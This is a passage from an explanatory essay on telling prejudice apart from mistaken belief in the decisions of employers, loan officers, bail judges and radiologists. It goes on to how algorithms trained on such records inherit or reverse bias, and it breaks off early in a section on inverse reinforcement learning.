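| | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in correct answers | Gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Younger minus older | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

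The usual method compares the first two columns. Employers offered Indians more than Americans, although Americans scored slightly higher (a difference that could be due to chance), so an analyst would infer prejudice against Americans. Men's lead over women was larger in scores than in pay, so the analyst would also infer prejudice against men.

Both diagnoses change in the third column. Employers wrongly expected Indians to do much better, which more than explains the higher offers. If anything, the offers were 0.58 cents less generous to Indians than the employers' own estimates justified. The supposed prejudice against men shrinks from 2.27 cents to 0.84 because employers underestimated men's lead.

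In all three comparisons, the remainder counts against the group that employers expected to do better. That could reflect taste, or a wish to pay people equally, which Bohren and colleagues point out is hardly animus. But it would also happen if cautious employers put only part of the difference they expected into their offers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much taste was left, although it is good evidence that the usual method can identify the wrong cause.

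The employers then learned the groups' true average scores and made offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indians halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, as one would expect, since the employers had underestimated men's lead. Both changes moved offers closer to what the true scores would justify. The evidence for the second change is weaker, though it strengthens when the analysis compares offers by the same employer.

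The researchers did not ask for beliefs again after the correction, so they couldn't check whether new beliefs caused the new offers. Some employers may have changed their offers to please the researchers. Practice is a less likely explanation, because the first ten offers averaged about the same as the next ten.

### Tests that do without beliefs

Asking people what they believe is awkward, and often impossible with old records, so some economists have looked for tests that don't require it. Martin and Marx (2022), in *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, derived conditions on average outcomes that indicate prejudice whatever the deciders privately learned about each person. Suppose an employer with accurate beliefs uses a single bar, hiring everyone they expect to answer at least 35 questions correctly. However much the employer knows about each person, those hired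 from each group should average at least 35, and those rejected should average at most 35. If the rejected women outscore the hired men on average, the employer could not have used the same bar for both.

This kind of comparison needs results for rejected applicants, which laboratory experiments can supply but lenders usually can't. Martin and Marx applied their test to a laboratory hiring experiment and to a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had sent employers identical résumés under different names. The test allows employers to have any amount of private information but assumes they interpret it correctly, so, like the outcome test, it can't separate dislike from mistaken belief.

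In an example from Deb and Renou (2021), two employers read the same applications. The first invites a man whom the second turns away, and the second invites a woman whom the first turns away. If both have the same beliefs about every applicant and each applies one standard to everyone, the more lenient employer should invite everybody the stricter one does. So if their beliefs are the same, the reversal means that at least one of them has different standards for men and women. The analyst can work this out without knowing how good any of the applicants were.

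The weak point is the assumption that the employers hold the same beliefs. The same reversal can occur if the first employer merely has a lower opinion of women's abilities. In Bohren and colleagues' experiment, male and female employers had the same beliefs about the gender gap, but Indian employers had a higher opinion of American workers than American employers did. The safety of the assumption therefore seems to depend on which groups of employers are compared.

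### Showing employers more

The first of the three remedies also avoids asking about beliefs. It varies how much employers see. If they see the average of x scores from the same kind of test, instead of a single score, the cut-off becomes

u + (τ / xη)(u − μ)

As x grows, the second term shrinks and the employer's opinion of the group matters less. What remains is the requirement u. Here are two of the employers from the earlier table, who set the same cut-off for F when they see one score:

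| Scores averaged | Cut-off for M | Cut-off for F: requires 6.4, believes 5 | Cut-off for F: requires 6, believes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 6.13 | 6.58 | 6.38 |
| 5 | 6.05 | 6.47 | 6.15 |
| Very many | 6.00 | 6.40 | 6.00 |

Most of the gap remains for the employer who demands more of F, while nearly all of it disappears for the employer with a low opinion of F. An analyst can solve for u from the cut-offs at just two different values of x, but can't tell from them whether the low opinion was correct, or whether it concerned the group's average, its spread or the test's precision.

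Economists had already used a version of this idea in which employers gain the extra information over time. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) used data from a survey that had followed young American men since 1979. The researchers had the men's scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, while employers could see their schooling but not their scores. If firms use schooling to guess at ability, they should rely on it less as they watch people work. As workers gain experience, their wages should therefore become more closely linked to their test scores and less closely linked to their schooling.

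The model also predicts how much the effect of schooling on wages should fall. If each extra year of schooling goes with a test score 0.2 units higher, and the effect of a unit of test score on wages rises by 0.10, then the effect of a year of schooling should fall by 0.02. This prediction helps distinguish learning by employers from other explanations, such as better-educated workers receiving more training, which would normally make schooling matter more over time. Altonji and Pierret found that the effect of schooling fell with experience while the effect of test scores rose. They found the same pattern with two other things employers rarely see, a father's education and a sibling's wage.

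Race was harder to test. If firms use race to guess at productivity, the pay gap between Black and white workers with similar test scores should start large and shrink as firms learn how productive each worker is. If firms obey the law and ignore race, but worse schools and fewer opportunities have left Black workers less productive on average, the gap should start small and widen with that learning. Altonji and Pierret concluded that statistical discrimination by race played a relatively minor role in the wage gap. They urged caution because worse access to training, or prejudice that matters more in senior jobs, could also widen the gap, and because they studied wages, not hiring.

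A later dissertation, *Three Essays on Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2013), used the same survey and did find statistical discrimination against Black workers. Its model allowed a worker's current employer to learn more about the worker than other firms do. So whether one finds statistical discrimination by race in this survey depends on what one assumes about how much each employer learns.

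Altonji and Pierret used "statistical discrimination" to mean stereotypes that are rational given a firm's information. This definition excludes officer 2, though they remarked that prejudiced employers may be especially unlikely to form accurate beliefs.

Varying the information can also fail in an experiment if the added evidence is of a different kind from the original. If researchers first show employers an applicant's education and then add an exam result, employers may think education is more informative about men and the exam more informative about women. The change in the gap then reflects those opinions as well as the employers' values, and Bohren and colleagues show that the analyst can no longer recover u.

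Employers must also process the evidence sensibly, and people often don't. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2014), whose laboratory experiment Martin and Marx reanalysed, found that full information about candidates' past performance reduced gender discrimination but did not eliminate it. A test of implicit stereotypes predicted both who started with biased beliefs and who adjusted them poorly when candidates reported their own performance. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2022) found that people rely too heavily on their own judgement of individuals and also apply crude group-level biases. A gap that remains despite good information may therefore reflect mistaken beliefs that the information did not correct.

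More information does not always narrow a pay gap that comes entirely from false beliefs, even when employers are perfectly rational. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, consider workers who produce either 1 or 0, and firms that pay each worker their expected productivity, so taste plays no part. Suppose half the workers in each of two groups are productive, but firms believe the shares are 20% and 10%. Without any information about individuals, average pay is 0.20 and 0.10. If everyone takes a test that is right 80% of the time, average pay rises to about 0.28 and 0.17, but the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.11. A perfect test would close it. An analyst who expected information to shrink any gap based on beliefs would wrongly attribute this one to taste.

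More information can also lower a group's pay. Escudé and colleagues split its effect into two parts. One comes from matching workers to suitable tasks, which never reduces average pay. The other comes from correcting firms' misperceptions, which raises pay for groups that firms underrate and lowers it for groups they overrate. If firms believe that 70% of a group is productive when the true share is 50%, and there are no tasks to match workers to, a perfect test cuts the group's average pay from 0.70 to 0.50. So a group can earn less than another equally skilled group even when firms have more information about it and a higher opinion of it.

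### Asking officers what they believe and telling them the truth

The second remedy is to ask. If we know the cut-off and the employer's beliefs, the formula gives us u. The third is to provide correct information and see who changes their decisions. The loan officers respond to the three remedies as follows, if they answer honestly and trust what they learn:

| | Lowest chance of repayment approved for B when bank statements reveal it | Stated repayment rate for B applicants with a score of 80% | Score cut-off for B after learning the true repayment rates |
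|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 (dislike) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Officer 2 (mistaken belief) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Officer 3 (accurate belief) | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Once officer 2 learns that B applicants repay as often as A applicants with the same score, he or she has no reason to take off ten points, and the cut-off for B drops to 70%, the same as for A. Officer 1 already knew the facts and goes on refusing B applicants below 80%. Officer 3 doesn't change either, because the true repayment rates match what this officer already believed. So an officer who doesn't change the cut-off after the correction isn't necessarily prejudiced. To tell, one has to know what the officer believed beforehand or what the correct figure was.

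People may not report their beliefs honestly when asked. Officer 1 might claim that only 70% of such B applicants repay, because a mistaken belief sounds better than a dislike. People may also decide first and then find a belief to justify the decision. Bohren and colleagues checked for this by offering half of their employers substantial payments for accurate estimates, and the two halves gave nearly identical answers. That is reassuring about anonymous people guessing maths scores, but a loan officer who fears a lawsuit has a much stronger motive to lie.

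The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires employers' beliefs about the spread of ability and the precision of the test, as well as the average, and people find questions about spread and precision hard. The experiment measured only beliefs about averages, which was enough to show that employers' beliefs were wrong but not enough to recover their preferences exactly.

Experimenters can rely less on stated beliefs by hiding what the groups are. Bohren and colleagues describe a design by Coffman, Exley and Niederle in which evaluators judge groups with the same distributions of performance, labeled either by something that invites stereotypes, such as gender, or by something that doesn't, such as month of birth. If evaluators know how each group performs but treat it differently once they know its gender, the difference comes from taste. The two situations can be made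 comparable enough only in a laboratory.

Motivated beliefs are harder to handle than lies. A fourth officer might dislike group B and have come to believe, sincerely, that its members are bad payers. This officer would say 70% even when paid for accuracy, just like officer 2. Bohren and colleagues propose telling the two apart by giving them correct information. An officer who was merely uninformed should then change their decisions, while one whose belief serves to justify dislike probably won't.

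This is a sensible test, but either response could mislead. Officer 2 might distrust whoever supplied the figures, or suspect that they came from a luckier year, and so ignore them. Officer 4 might lower the cut-off while researchers are watching and raise it again later. A single round of decisions straight after the correction can't rule out either. It would help to ask officers again what they believe, and to keep following their decisions after the study ends.

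The information also has to be correct, and accurate record-keeping doesn't guarantee that. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to record a speed below the true one when the driver is white than when the driver is from a minority, so the records understate white drivers' speeding. They also cite minority baseball pitchers, who change how they pitch because they expect biased umpires, and whose statistics look worse as a result. If a lender charged B applicants higher interest, some would default because of it, and the repayment rate on those loans would understate how well B applicants would repay on equal terms. Giving officer 2 that rate could reinforce the officer's mistaken belief.

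Accurate information can increase discrimination even when it shows an employer that the gap between two groups is smaller than they thought, because the employer may start paying more attention to the gap when choosing between applicants.

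## Algorithms trained on the records of judges, recruiters and doctors

Lenders, courts, employers and hospitals have years of files showing what their staff decided and, for some cases, what happened next, but they seldom know what the staff believed. A developer who trains an algorithm on these files must choose between predicting the human's decision, such as whether the officer approved a loan (a *decision label*), and predicting the outcome that followed, such as whether the borrower repaid (an *outcome label*).

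An algorithm trained on decision labels imitates the officer, with the limits described earlier. Outcome labels largely avoid the officer's values and beliefs if the file contains everything the officer knew. A model trained on repayments to officer 1 or officer 2 would predict that B borrowers repay as often as A borrowers with the same score. The data would include no B borrowers below 80%, but if the model extrapolated the pattern, it would recommend lending to B from 70%. A model trained on officer 3's loans would predict that B borrowers repay ten points less often, and would keep the cut-off at 80%. Training on outcomes would therefore remove the effects of the dislike and the mistake but keep the effect of the accurate belief.

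Real loan officers usually know things that the file leaves out, and the lender sees repayments only on loans that an officer granted. Outcomes that exist only when a human decided one way are called *selective labels*. Because of the missing information and the selective labels, the officer's values and mistakes can again affect the model.

### One set of loans, three training targets

Suppose 120 applicants from each group have identical files, and 75% of each group would repay. The officer also interviews each applicant and forms an impression, which nobody writes down. In each group, 40 applicants make a good impression and have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 make a middling one and have a 75% chance, and 40 make a poor one and have a 60% chance.

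Officer 1 requires 70% from A and 80% from B, and so lends to 80 A applicants (good and middling) and 40 B applicants (good only). Of these borrowers, 66 from A and 36 from B repay. A developer could train a model on these records in three ways:

| What the model predicts | Files it learns from | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer approves | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
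| The borrower repays | Borrowers only | 82.5% | 90% |
| The officer approves and the borrower repays | All applicants | 55% | 30% |

None of the three models gives the true figure of 75% for both groups. The first has learned officer 1's double standard, and so has the third, because it counts everybody the officer refused as a failure. The second makes the opposite error and rates B applicants as *safer* than A applicants with the same file. The B borrowers it learned from had to impress the officer more, but its data doesn't include the officer's impressions, so the model attributes their good record to their group.

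Officer 2 would lend to the same people and so produce exactly the same table.

With officer 3, B applicants really are ten points less likely to repay at every level of impression, so 65% of them would repay overall. The 40 who get loans repay 80% of the time. The second model would estimate the gap between the groups at 2.5 points, when the true gap is ten.

### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, showed that the pattern in the table is general. They were examining the common claim that an algorithm trained on data from biased people must inherit their bias. In their main model, a police officer sees a person's recorded characteristics X, race R (1 for African Americans, 0 for white people) and other clues U that never reach the data, such as how the person behaved. The officer searches if

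P(contraband | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

Here c is the cost of a search relative to the value of a find, and τ is the officer's bias. An officer with a larger τ needs less suspicion to search an African American.

A developer then trains an algorithm on the searches to predict from X and R who is carrying contraband. Officers choose people who behave suspiciously, so the searched group is riskier than the public and the algorithm overestimates everyone's risk. But as τ rises, officers search more African Americans who aren't behaving suspiciously, and those searches usually find nothing. The algorithm's estimate for African Americans falls, while its estimate for white people stays the same. If officers were so biased that they searched every African American they stopped, the algorithm would estimate African Americans' risk correctly and overestimate only white people's. An automated search rule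 would therefore pick out fewer African Americans the more biased the officers were, which Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*.

In lending and hiring, bias produces fewer records of the disfavoured group instead of more, but the algorithm's error still favours that group. A manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard hires only the most promising ones, so the algorithm overestimates how productive Black applicants are. Conversely, if a decision-maker deliberately favours a group, an algorithm trained on outcomes may treat that group worse.

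Rambachan and Roth also proved that the other two targets inherit the bias. Software that automates hiring is commonly trained on the human decision. Some medical applications count untested patients as healthy, which amounts to using the combined target in the loan table.

The choice of target therefore matters as much as how biased the humans were. Their bias affects only who is in the data when the labels are outcomes, but it changes the label itself with the other two targets.

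To test this on realistic data, they used records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, covering more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as the clue hidden from the algorithm. They used half of the searches to estimate how likely each kind of person was to be carrying contraband. From the other half, they simulated biased police forces by deleting searches, using a different cut-off for each race. Each force kept half of the searches, but the African-American share of them ranged from 80% to 95% across forces.

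They then trained all three kinds of model on the remaining data. As the bias increased, the model trained on contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, and the other two placed more there. The simulation shows that the mechanism works with real people's characteristics, but because the researchers created the bias themselves, it doesn't show that an algorithm trained on the actual searches would have favoured African Americans.

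Bias reversal also depends on assumptions that often fail. The officer must have useful private information, and the outcome must be measured fairly, which it wouldn't be if officers planted evidence on Black suspects or ignored evidence against white ones. The result only compares algorithms trained on more and less biased data. It doesn't imply that either algorithm is fair, and an estimate that is too favourable is still wrong.

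The effect of removing race from the data depends on how well the remaining characteristics reveal it. If they reveal it almost perfectly, as postcode nearly did for the loan officers, the algorithm behaves as if race were still included. If they reveal it only partly, the officers' bias can either raise or lower the algorithm's estimates for African Americans relative to those for white people. For example, if the extra African Americans whom biased officers search have characteristics that are more common among white people, unsuccessful searches of these people lower the algorithm's estimate for white people more than for African Americans.

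### Comparing an algorithm with bail judges

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than a person. When an algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this problem in bail decisions. They used records of about 555,000 defendants in New York City and trained an algorithm on those whom judges had released. The algorithm used the charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only this risk.

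One of their solutions again compares lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so the researchers know from the records how each one behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did. This method can test jailing defendants the judge released, but not releasing defendants the judge jailed, because there is no record of how they would have behaved if released.

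The judges released many defendants whom the algorithm rated as very high risk. Of the riskiest 1%, they released nearly half, and more than half of those missed a court date. In one simulation, using the algorithm's ranking to decide whom to jail cut missed court dates (which the study calls "crime") by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. These two figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from released defendants who looked similar on paper. If judges had good reasons for jailing people that weren't in the records, the figures are too optimistic.

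A judge who prevents fewer missed court dates than the algorithm may have another goal, such as preventing violence or limiting racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such goals and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they looked at, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The judges therefore probably weren't accepting more missed court dates to achieve one of these goals. But judges may have aims that nobody checked, such as sparing a defendant who would lose a job or custody of a child.

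### Whether any preferences could explain the choices

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tested a stated class of preferences all at once rather than one aim at a time. He asked whether any of them, combined with accurate beliefs, could have produced a judge's decisions. If none could, the judge must be making systematic mistakes about risk.

Suppose a judge has accurate beliefs and releases everyone whose risk of missing court is below some threshold, which may depend on a few characteristics such as race and age. The analyst doesn't know the threshold or what the judge privately learned about each person. But as in Martin and Marx's hiring test, among defendants of the same race and age, the average risk in any group of released people can't exceed the threshold, and the average risk in any group of jailed people can't be below it.

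Researchers can often set an upper limit on the share of jailed defendants who would have missed court, even though they can't observe it. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants with short criminal records, and nine miss court. If all ten jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be 19, so at most 19 of the 100 would miss court if everyone were released. A strict judge who sees similar defendants releases 50 of every 100, and four miss court. At most 15 of the 50 defendants the strict judge jailed, or 30%, would therefore have missed court.

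Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age who have long records, and 45% of them miss court. The judge's threshold would have to be at least 45% to explain these releases and at most 30% to explain jailing the people with short records, which is impossible. This judge must be giving too little weight to criminal records, no matter how bad he or she thinks jail is compared with a missed court date.

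Rambachan applied a test of this kind to New York City judges and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. The true share could be higher, because the test doesn't detect every mistake. The judges who made these mistakes seemed to respond too little to the differences between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Rambachan also estimated that letting an algorithm make only the kinds of decisions where the mistakes occurred would improve on leaving every decision to the judges.

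Whether a judge's decisions count as mistakes depends on which preferences the analyst allows. If judges may care about any characteristic for its own sake, a judge who releases people with long records may like releasing them, and no pattern of decisions can count as a mistake. To find mistakes, the analyst must assume that some characteristics matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. That assumption is plausible for the number of missed court dates, but less plausible for having children, which may be both evidence of stability and a reason for mercy.

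The loan officers show how much this choice matters. If an analyst allows the required chance of repayment to differ between groups A and B, officer 1 correctly passes the test, but officer 2 also passes because the two make the same decisions. If the analyst instead rules out any preference between the groups, both officers fail, and the analyst wrongly concludes that officer 1 is bad at predicting repayment. As with Hull's check on a judge's ranking, an analyst can safely detect only errors that change the order of applicants *within* a group, such as being too impressed by a smart suit.

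### Radiologists who differ in skill

Two people can also share the same values, hold no false beliefs, and still decide differently because one gets more information from the same evidence. Chest X-rays are useful for studying this because radiologists diagnose pneumonia at widely different rates.

Suppose two radiologists each read X-rays for 100 similar patients, of whom 20 have pneumonia. Both think missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so both diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 10%. Each sorts the X-rays into three piles, but the first is better at it:

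| How the X-ray looks to the radiologist | Patients | Have pneumonia (skilled radiologist) | Have pneumonia (less skilled radiologist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 1 (2%) | 4 (8%) |
| Doubtful | 25 | 2 (8%) | 5 (20%) |
| Suspicious | 25 | 17 (68%) | 11 (44%) |

The skilled radiologist diagnoses only the 25 suspicious cases and misses three patients. For the less skilled radiologist, the chance of disease in the doubtful pile is also above 10%, so this radiologist diagnoses 50 patients and still misses four.

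The second radiologist made 25 more diagnoses than the first but also missed one more case. If the two differed only in caution, the one who made more diagnoses should have missed fewer cases, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. An analyst who saw only the diagnosis rates would probably decide that the second radiologist was more afraid of missing a case. Using the judge-leniency method from the bail studies, an analyst would compare the extra diagnoses with the change in missed cases and get an impossible result, that the 25 extra diagnoses had found minus one case of pneumonia.

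Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) used this reasoning in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* to separate skill from preferences among radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration. X-rays there are assigned largely according to who is working at the time, so different radiologists see similar patients. A missed case shows up in the records when a patient sent away without a diagnosis is found to have pneumonia soon afterwards. In *Selection with Skills*, an early version of the project, Chan reported that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had more missed cases among the patients they cleared, the same pattern as in the example.

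The records don't show which diagnoses were false alarms. But if two radiologists see similar patients, the same share of each one's patients should have pneumonia. An analyst who estimates that share can work out how many cases each radiologist saw, subtract the missed ones to get the number correctly diagnosed, and treat the remaining diagnoses as false alarms. In the example, the less skilled radiologist missed 4 of 20 cases, so 16 of the 50 diagnoses were correct and 34 were false alarms. The skilled radiologist raised only 8 false alarms. A radiologist who misses more cases and also raises more false alarms has less skill, but one who raises more false alarms and misses fewer cases may just be more cautious.

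The estimates suggest that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly compensate by diagnosing more people. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, reported that the study covered more than 4 million possible pneumonia cases and that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

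Chan and colleagues also found that improving skill would do more good than making everyone follow the same guideline. In the example, if the hospital told the less skilled radiologist to diagnose only 25 patients, as the skilled one does, there would be 20 fewer false alarms but five more missed cases (nine instead of four), which the radiologists consider as bad as 45 false alarms.

We can be fairly confident that radiologists differ in skill, since caution alone can't explain why those who diagnose more also miss more. The estimate of what they value is less certain because it assumes that they know how skilled they are and choose the best cut-off for their ability. Radiologists who underestimate their skill would diagnose too many people, so the model would overestimate their fear of missing a case.

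The less skilled radiologist is right to diagnose pneumonia in doubtful cases, given how little he or she can tell from the X-rays. A model that could read X-rays better than either radiologist wouldn't need that margin of safety, but if it were trained on the less skilled radiologist's labels, it would learn to diagnose pneumonia in those cases too. To serve the radiologist's aims, it would have to keep the 10% threshold and apply it to its own, better estimates.

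### How a copy can beat the original

Psychologists found in the 1960s that an algorithm trained only on a person's decisions can often do better than that person. They built a formula to predict an expert's judgments, then used it in place of the expert, a technique they called *bootstrapping*.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas that imitated them. Each psychologist had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgments, giving each score a fixed weight. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, but 86% of the formulas matched those diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. When he fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formula was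 still more accurate than the psychologist 79% of the time.

The explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get tired, bored or distracted, and may judge the same case differently on another day. A formula captures how someone usually weighs the evidence, and then does it the same way every time. Goldberg's analysis puts numbers on this. A formula's accuracy, measured as its correlation with the true diagnosis, is

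G × Rₑ

where Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible formula of this kind, and G measures how closely the psychologist's usual weighting agrees with it. On average Rₑ was 0.46 and G was 0.68, which gives 0.31. To get the psychologist's own accuracy, we multiply by how consistently he or she followed the formula, which was 0.77. That brings it down to 0.24. Psychologists also noticed some useful patterns that a simple weighted sum can't express, which brought it back up to 0.28.

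Kleinberg and colleagues similarly found that an algorithm trained to predict judges' decisions, rather than defendants' behaviour, did better than the judges at deciding whom to release.

Bootstrapping removes only errors that vary from case to case. Suppose officer 2's mood moves the cut-off for B applicants up or down by five points from day to day. On a good day the officer approves a B applicant with a score of 77%, and on a bad day refuses another with 83%. A model that follows the officer's usual decision will use a cut-off of 80% every day, which removes the effect of mood but keeps the officer's ten-point mistake. A model will also keep a taste like officer 1's, and any error that always leans the same way, such as tired radiologists overlooking things.

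When Goldberg averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists, accuracy rose to 0.35, but a formula fitted to this average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, leaving the formula little to remove. Goldberg quoted Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who had warned that if judges share a misconception about some piece of evidence, a model of them will misuse that evidence too.

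It is tempting to see successful bootstrapping as proof that the formula has extracted the expert's knowledge. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave good reason to doubt this. He and Bernard Corrigan compared formulas fitted to judges with formulas whose weights they had drawn at random, making sure only that each piece of evidence counted in the right direction. They also tried giving everything equal weight. The numbers below are correlations with the true answer:

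| Task | Judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

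Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better every time. The experts knew which facts to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but how they weighed those facts added little or nothing. So a copy outperforming an expert is weak evidence that it has learned what the expert believes, let alone what the expert wants.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas fitted to their predictions were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for heavy skew in some of the ratios, and found that 72% of the formulas were then more accurate than the officers they were fitted to. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was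 80% accurate.

The general finding has held up. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined the results of many such studies and found that the formulas did better than the people, especially when the right answer could be measured objectively.

### When inconsistency helps an algorithm learn

As well as canceling out, random error in human judgments can help an algorithm correct a bias if the developer also has outcome data. Cowgill (2020) explained how this works in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* and tested it on job applicants.

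Suppose a recruiter repeatedly fills a single interview slot by choosing between two applicants, one from a famous university and the other from an obscure one. Of the applicants from obscure universities, 60% would pass the interview, compared with 30% of those from famous universities. The recruiter prefers famous universities but sometimes picks the other applicant on a whim. The company records only who received an offer, so the training target is again the combined one, and applicants who were never interviewed look the same as those who failed.

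If the recruiter picks the obscure applicant in 40 out of 100 cases, the company makes 24 offers to obscure applicants and 18 to famous ones. An algorithm trained on these records will always favour the obscure applicants, and 60% of its choices will pass, compared with 42% of the recruiter's. If the recruiter is more consistent and picks the obscure applicant only 20 times, the company makes 12 offers to obscure applicants and 24 to famous ones. The algorithm will then always favour the famous applicants, and only 30% of its choices will pass. The recruiter does better, at 36%, by occasionally picking the obscure applicant on a whim. In this example, the algorithm corrects the bias if the recruiter picks the better applicant more than a third of the time, and worsens it otherwise.

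This is consistent with the finding that combined targets inherit bias. The algorithm in the first case still underrates the obscure applicants, because it estimates that they are a third more likely to get an offer when they are twice as likely to pass. But it only has to rank them first to choose correctly. If the company had recorded who was interviewed, the algorithm could have compared pass rates directly and found the true 60% and 30%. That would work because Cowgill assumes the recruiter's whims are unrelated to how good the applicant is. If the recruiter had instead picked obscure applicants who seemed unusually promising, their pass rate would be too high, as in Rambachan and Roth's model.

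The recruiter's preference for famous universities could also come from a false belief that their graduates are better. Cowgill notes that the model works the same way as long as the recruiter is slow to learn from experience. So an algorithm can correct the bias without anyone finding out whether a false belief caused it.

In one experiment, a large company trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. The company then let the algorithm overrule its human screeners in randomly selected cases. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew how the applicants had been selected. Applicants whom the algorithm chose but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those whom both would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired.

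Many of these applicants were people the screeners tended to pass over, such as those without a referral, experience or a degree from an elite college. The algorithm also selected more women and members of racial minorities. As the theory predicts, the largest gains came from kinds of applicants whom the screeners had usually rejected but treated inconsistently. This is strong evidence that the algorithm chose better than the screeners at this company. Passing an interview is itself a human judgment, so an algorithm trained to predict it could learn the interviewers' preferences, but the new employees' higher productivity suggests that this one learned more than those preferences.

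Developers often judge a model by how well it predicts past records. The theory implies that an algorithm trained on the records of consistently biased recruiters will look best on this test, because those recruiters are the easiest to predict, even though the algorithm has only copied their bias. Records from erratic recruiters are harder to predict but contain more evidence about the applicants whom recruiters usually turn away. Cowgill suggests that experts' records may sometimes be worse training data than novices' because experts are more consistent, and so less likely to try someone they expect to fail.

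## Inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator holds false beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind people's decisions instead of copying them. But most IRL methods assume the demonstrator knows how the world works, so they would interpret officer 2's mistake as dislike.

The difficulty arises even in a single decision. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 20% and the harm of getting wet at 10. The expected harm of going without an umbrella is 20% × 10 = 2, so this person takes one whenever the bother of carrying it is less than 2. Someone else puts the chance at 40% and the harm at 5. The expected harm is again 2, so both people take umbrellas on the same occasions, although the first minds getting wet twice as much.

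We can learn more by watching a person over many days if we know what they believe. If someone trusts the weather forecast and takes an umbrella only when it gives at least a 20% chance of rain, getting wet must be five times as bad for them as carrying the umbrella. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses one-off choices like this and finds that preferences are easier to identify when outcomes are more uncertain. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, for example, everyone who would rather carry an umbrella than get wet would behave identically.

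If the same person privately doubled every forecast, they would take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain was at least 10%. We would wrongly conclude that they find getting wet ten times as bad as carrying the umbrella.

### Decisions with later consequences

IRL usually deals with sequences of decisions, which researchers describe with a *Markov decision process*. A person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The person wants as much total reward as possible, but multiplies each reward by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for every step they have to wait for it. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it is likely to lead:

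Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and Σ adds up over all the states that could come next. Someone who always took the action with the highest Q would be perfectly predictable, and people aren't. IRL therefore usually assumes a *softmax* rule, under which better actions are more likely but not certain:

probability of a in state s = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q(s, a′) over all available actions a′)

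With two actions, this is the reward-model formula with Q-values in place of scores, so the demonstrator again has an 88% chance of choosing an action whose Q-value is 2 higher than the other's.

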